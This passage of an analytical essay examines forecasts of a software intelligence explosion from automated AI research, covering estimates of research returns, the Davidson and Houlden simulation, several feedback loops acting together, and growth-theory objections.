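| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for computer vision has the best data, but its range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is still 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. It divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

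These figures mostly cover algorithmic efficiency. Forethought added improvements in capability and in what developers do to a model after its initial training, and arrived at an estimate of 1 to 4. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments and automated researchers might not.

More recent growth rates don't narrow the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates the returns to research, r, as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. It cites estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so effort may have roughly tripled each year. The estimates it cites for the yearly gain in efficiency range from 2.5-fold at the frontier to tenfold, which give r values of 0.8 and 2.1.

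The same paper also tests whether today's loop, with humans still in it, sustains itself. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to accelerate, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, roughly three-fifths of what is needed. The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising.

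### A simulation of the whole explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, bases a forecast on these estimates. Its simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and compute stays fixed from then on. Its inputs are an initial speed-up, a value of r and a distance to the limits of software.

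The initial speed-up is a one-time gain. Davidson and Houlden's formula weights thinking and experiment compute equally and sets λ at 0.6. Thirty times the headcount then speeds up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8 times, while thirty times the speed gives 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Together they speed up progress about 15 times. Guesses from five AI researchers in a survey imply a speed-up of 10 or 28 times, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements beforehand.

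They took r from computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before automation arrives | 1.2 |

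The simulation draws a starting value of r between 0.4 and 3.6, then lowers r steadily as software improves, until r reaches zero at the limit of software progress. In the median case, r falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit, measured in logarithms, so progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

That distance is the least certain number. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then add room for improvement beyond the brain, which has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data over those years. They estimate the total distance at 6 to 16 factors of ten and admit that much of this is guesswork.

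The simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and an 18% chance that ten years would. Software supplied about half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on those results. If the initial speed-up stayed constant, the chance of each outcome would be the chance of drawing a speed-up large enough to produce it.

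| Progress at recent rates | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial speed-up simply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs that accelerate roughly offset the runs that slow down or hit a limit. In the four-month figures, however, acceleration doubles one of the two chances and accounts for all of the other. Allowing for the time needed to retrain each new model hardly changes the results, because the developer can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

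### Counting smarter researchers as extra copies

Davidson and Houlden don't give quality its own variable. Like Forethought's earlier report, they count more capable AI as extra doublings of software. Toy machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They chose 2, which is why r doubles in the first adjustment. In the general condition, if headcount rises in step with A, choosing 2 is the same as assuming that speed and quality together contribute as much as headcount.

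The forecast of acceleration depends on that choice. Without it, the median r would be 0.6 and the typical run would slow down from the start. In an appendix, they estimate r from efficiency alone at 1 to 2 and conclude that it is fairly likely to be above 1 even without smarter AI. But that estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together would reduce r by 70%, to between 0.3 and 0.6.

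They cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many AI copies, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. On that estimate, a company could go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by nearly three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

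With hardware fixed, effective compute rises only through A, so the estimate implies values for all three elasticities. Copies rise a thousandfold when A rises a million-fold, so a is 0.5. Speed rises fourfold over the same range, so b is about 0.1. For quality, the AI Futures Model's ratio of 3.7 between top and median researchers gives a 33-fold gain over 2.7 such gaps, so m is about 0.25. Eli Lifland's median case has almost exactly the same value for m, but the two aren't independent because both use the ratio of 3.7.

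The number of copies rises only a thousandfold because more capable models also cost more to run. The developer gives up half the possible growth in headcount, measured in logarithms, for speed and quality. Whether this is a good trade depends on λ. Each loop below accelerates if β is lower than the number shown.

| λ | All gains go into copies | Greenblatt's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
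| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

At λ = 0.5, the mixture helps but wouldn't keep the loop from stalling in the earlier example, where β is 0.7. If parallel researchers barely duplicated each other's work, the developer would do better to make copies.

The mixture is also less favourable than the factor of 2 that Davidson and Houlden use. In their formula, with quality multiplying the result, the mixture speeds up progress about 520-fold, as would a little over a billion times as many copies. A million is 20 doublings and a billion is 30, so each doubling of efficiency counts as 1.5 doublings of software rather than 2, and the median r falls from 1.2 to 0.9. A ratio of 3.7 may well be too low, and a somewhat higher one would put r back above 1. But I find it uncomfortable that whether r is above 1 depends on how much better the best researchers are than the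 median.

Greenblatt's estimate for quality is a long extrapolation. It equates a million-fold increase in effective compute with moving up a profession's ranking by a factor of 100 million, even though nobody ranks above the top expert.

### Several loops at once

Hardware could help software keep progress accelerating, because AI researchers could design better chips and the money that AI earns could pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50% for software by itself, about 65% for improvements in chip technology by themselves, and about 80% for chip production.

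Loops that would each stall separately can accelerate together. When two linked technologies each fall short of the threshold, growth accelerates if the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls. In the example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, software falls short by 0.2. If chip technology falls short by 0.4, and a 1% improvement in either technology speeds up progress in the other by 0.3%, the product of the cross-effects is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. This is slightly larger than the product of the shortfalls, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so both technologies accelerate.

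*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Research in one sector can raise productivity in others, and higher output can finance more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. The paper expresses this condition using a table of how strongly each input speeds up the accumulation of every other. The table's largest eigenvalue (a measure of its overall strength) must exceed 1.

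Davidson and colleagues' simple simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years. It assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, with parameters that match trends in AI progress. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition, since a sector where AI does 5% of the work still needs people for the other 95%. The six years are counted from the start of the simulation, not from a calendar date.

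The economic loops are slower than the software loop because factories take years to build. Better researchers may also help less in chip technology, where even a brilliant design still has to be manufactured. In the wider model, though, it matters less whether software alone reaches the threshold. A software loop with an r of 0.9 would stall on its own, but modest help from chips would be enough to keep it going.

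### Whether quality can keep improving

The general condition treats m as constant, so every doubling of software multiplies quality by the same factor. Quality gains might instead become harder to obtain, as ideas do. Suppose each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to quality, starting from an elasticity of 0.5. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, software growth accelerates at first but peaks at only 37% above its initial rate, when A has risen 20-fold. Growth then slows, returning to its initial rate when A has risen about 3,300-fold.

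AI might also become a better researcher in only some areas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this as very likely and predicts temporary "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI can't improve hold back the rest. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Recent tests give mixed evidence on m. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. At that growth rate, the three-month doubling time for experimental taste in TasteVal implies an m of about 1.2, which would easily prevent a stall. The 15-month doubling time for the quality of final results implies an m of only 0.24. Both figures come from problems that can be scored reliably.

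A reasonable reply is that quality only has to keep improving until software approaches its limits, and the range of human ability gives no sign that the best people are near the top of what is possible. Davidson and Houlden also allow for declining returns, since r in their simulation falls with every doubling. They concede that r could fall much sooner than they assume, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. Even if quality stopped improving early, the improvement up to that point would act as a one-time gain.

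### Whether quality is counted twice

Historical estimates of r divide progress in software by growth in the number of human researchers. If those researchers were also getting better, some of the progress came from that improvement, and the estimates are too high. Raising r further because AI researchers will improve would then count some of the same gain twice. Forethought acknowledges that the average quality of researchers may have changed over the period covered by the computer vision estimate.

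A small rise in researcher quality would be enough to bring the estimate for computer vision below 1. If quality rose by 20% with each doubling of headcount and multiplied progress directly, the gain at λ = 0.6 would be equivalent to having 36% more researchers. Each recorded doubling of headcount would then have been 1.44 doublings of effort, and the estimate would fall from 1.4 to 0.97.

The simplest form of the double-counting charge can be answered reasonably well. Past progress in human quality is separate from future progress in AI quality, so a forecaster who subtracts the first can legitimately add the second. It is also unclear whether human quality improved. If average quality in AI research fell, as Ekerdt and Wu found for American research as a whole, historical estimates of r are too low.

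A more plausible overlap is between two of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments to r. They double r because AI becomes more capable, then multiply it by another 1.45 for improvements after initial training, which also work largely by making models more capable. The two adjustments apply to different stages of development, so they needn't overlap completely, but together they nearly triple r. Removing the second would reduce the median from 1.2 to about 0.8.

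### If ideas aren't what slows growth

All these models assume that progress gets harder as technology advances. Many growth theorists explain the historical record differently. In what Phil Trammell calls second-wave endogenous growth models, a larger population develops a wider range of products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. In these models, steady growth doesn't require that number to rise, and most of the huge increase in research effort since the 1930s went into developing more kinds of products.

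The second-wave story could still be true even though Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell within individual industries and products. When a product becomes too hard to improve, firms may drop it and start on a new one where the easy improvements remain.

But Trammell has found a serious problem with nearly all of these models. If growth in a product depends on how many researchers work on it, an economy could grow faster by making fewer products. Spreading 1,000 researchers over 50 products instead of 100 would double the number on each. In these models, a large enough quantity of the remaining products also makes up for the lost variety. Taken literally, the models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in almost no time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough, and that any country could have done this already.

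He sees two ways out. One is that each product may have a maximum rate of improvement, no matter how many researchers work on it or how brilliant they are. Automation would still speed up growth, because robots could build more robots and would gradually get better at it, but the acceleration might be slow. If the maximum were 5% a year, the rate at which robots multiply would take about 14 years to double. Faster researchers might help, though, if the limit reflected how long people take to think rather than how long tests take to run.

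Alternatively, the economy may have wasted most of its research by spreading it over too many products. If so, AI researchers could bring explosive growth by coordinating well enough to concentrate on a few products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers. Trammell considers this much less plausible. His best guess is that progress per researcher has declined mostly, but not entirely, because ideas have become harder to find.

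Forecasters of AI software can reply that they measure r within AI and related fields, not across the whole economy, so their estimates don't depend on which theory explains American growth. This answers the argument about product variety, but it doesn't rule out a maximum rate that human researchers may never have come close to.

Like researchers who move to a new product, AI researchers who run out of improvements to one kind of model can switch to another, as many did when language models overtook image recognition. A β measured within one kind of model would then exaggerate how quickly ideas run out. Davidson and Houlden leave such switches out of their simulation, and they also leave out the opposite possibility, that the current approach stops working soon after automation. They say the simulation therefore understates the chance of both very fast and very slow progress.
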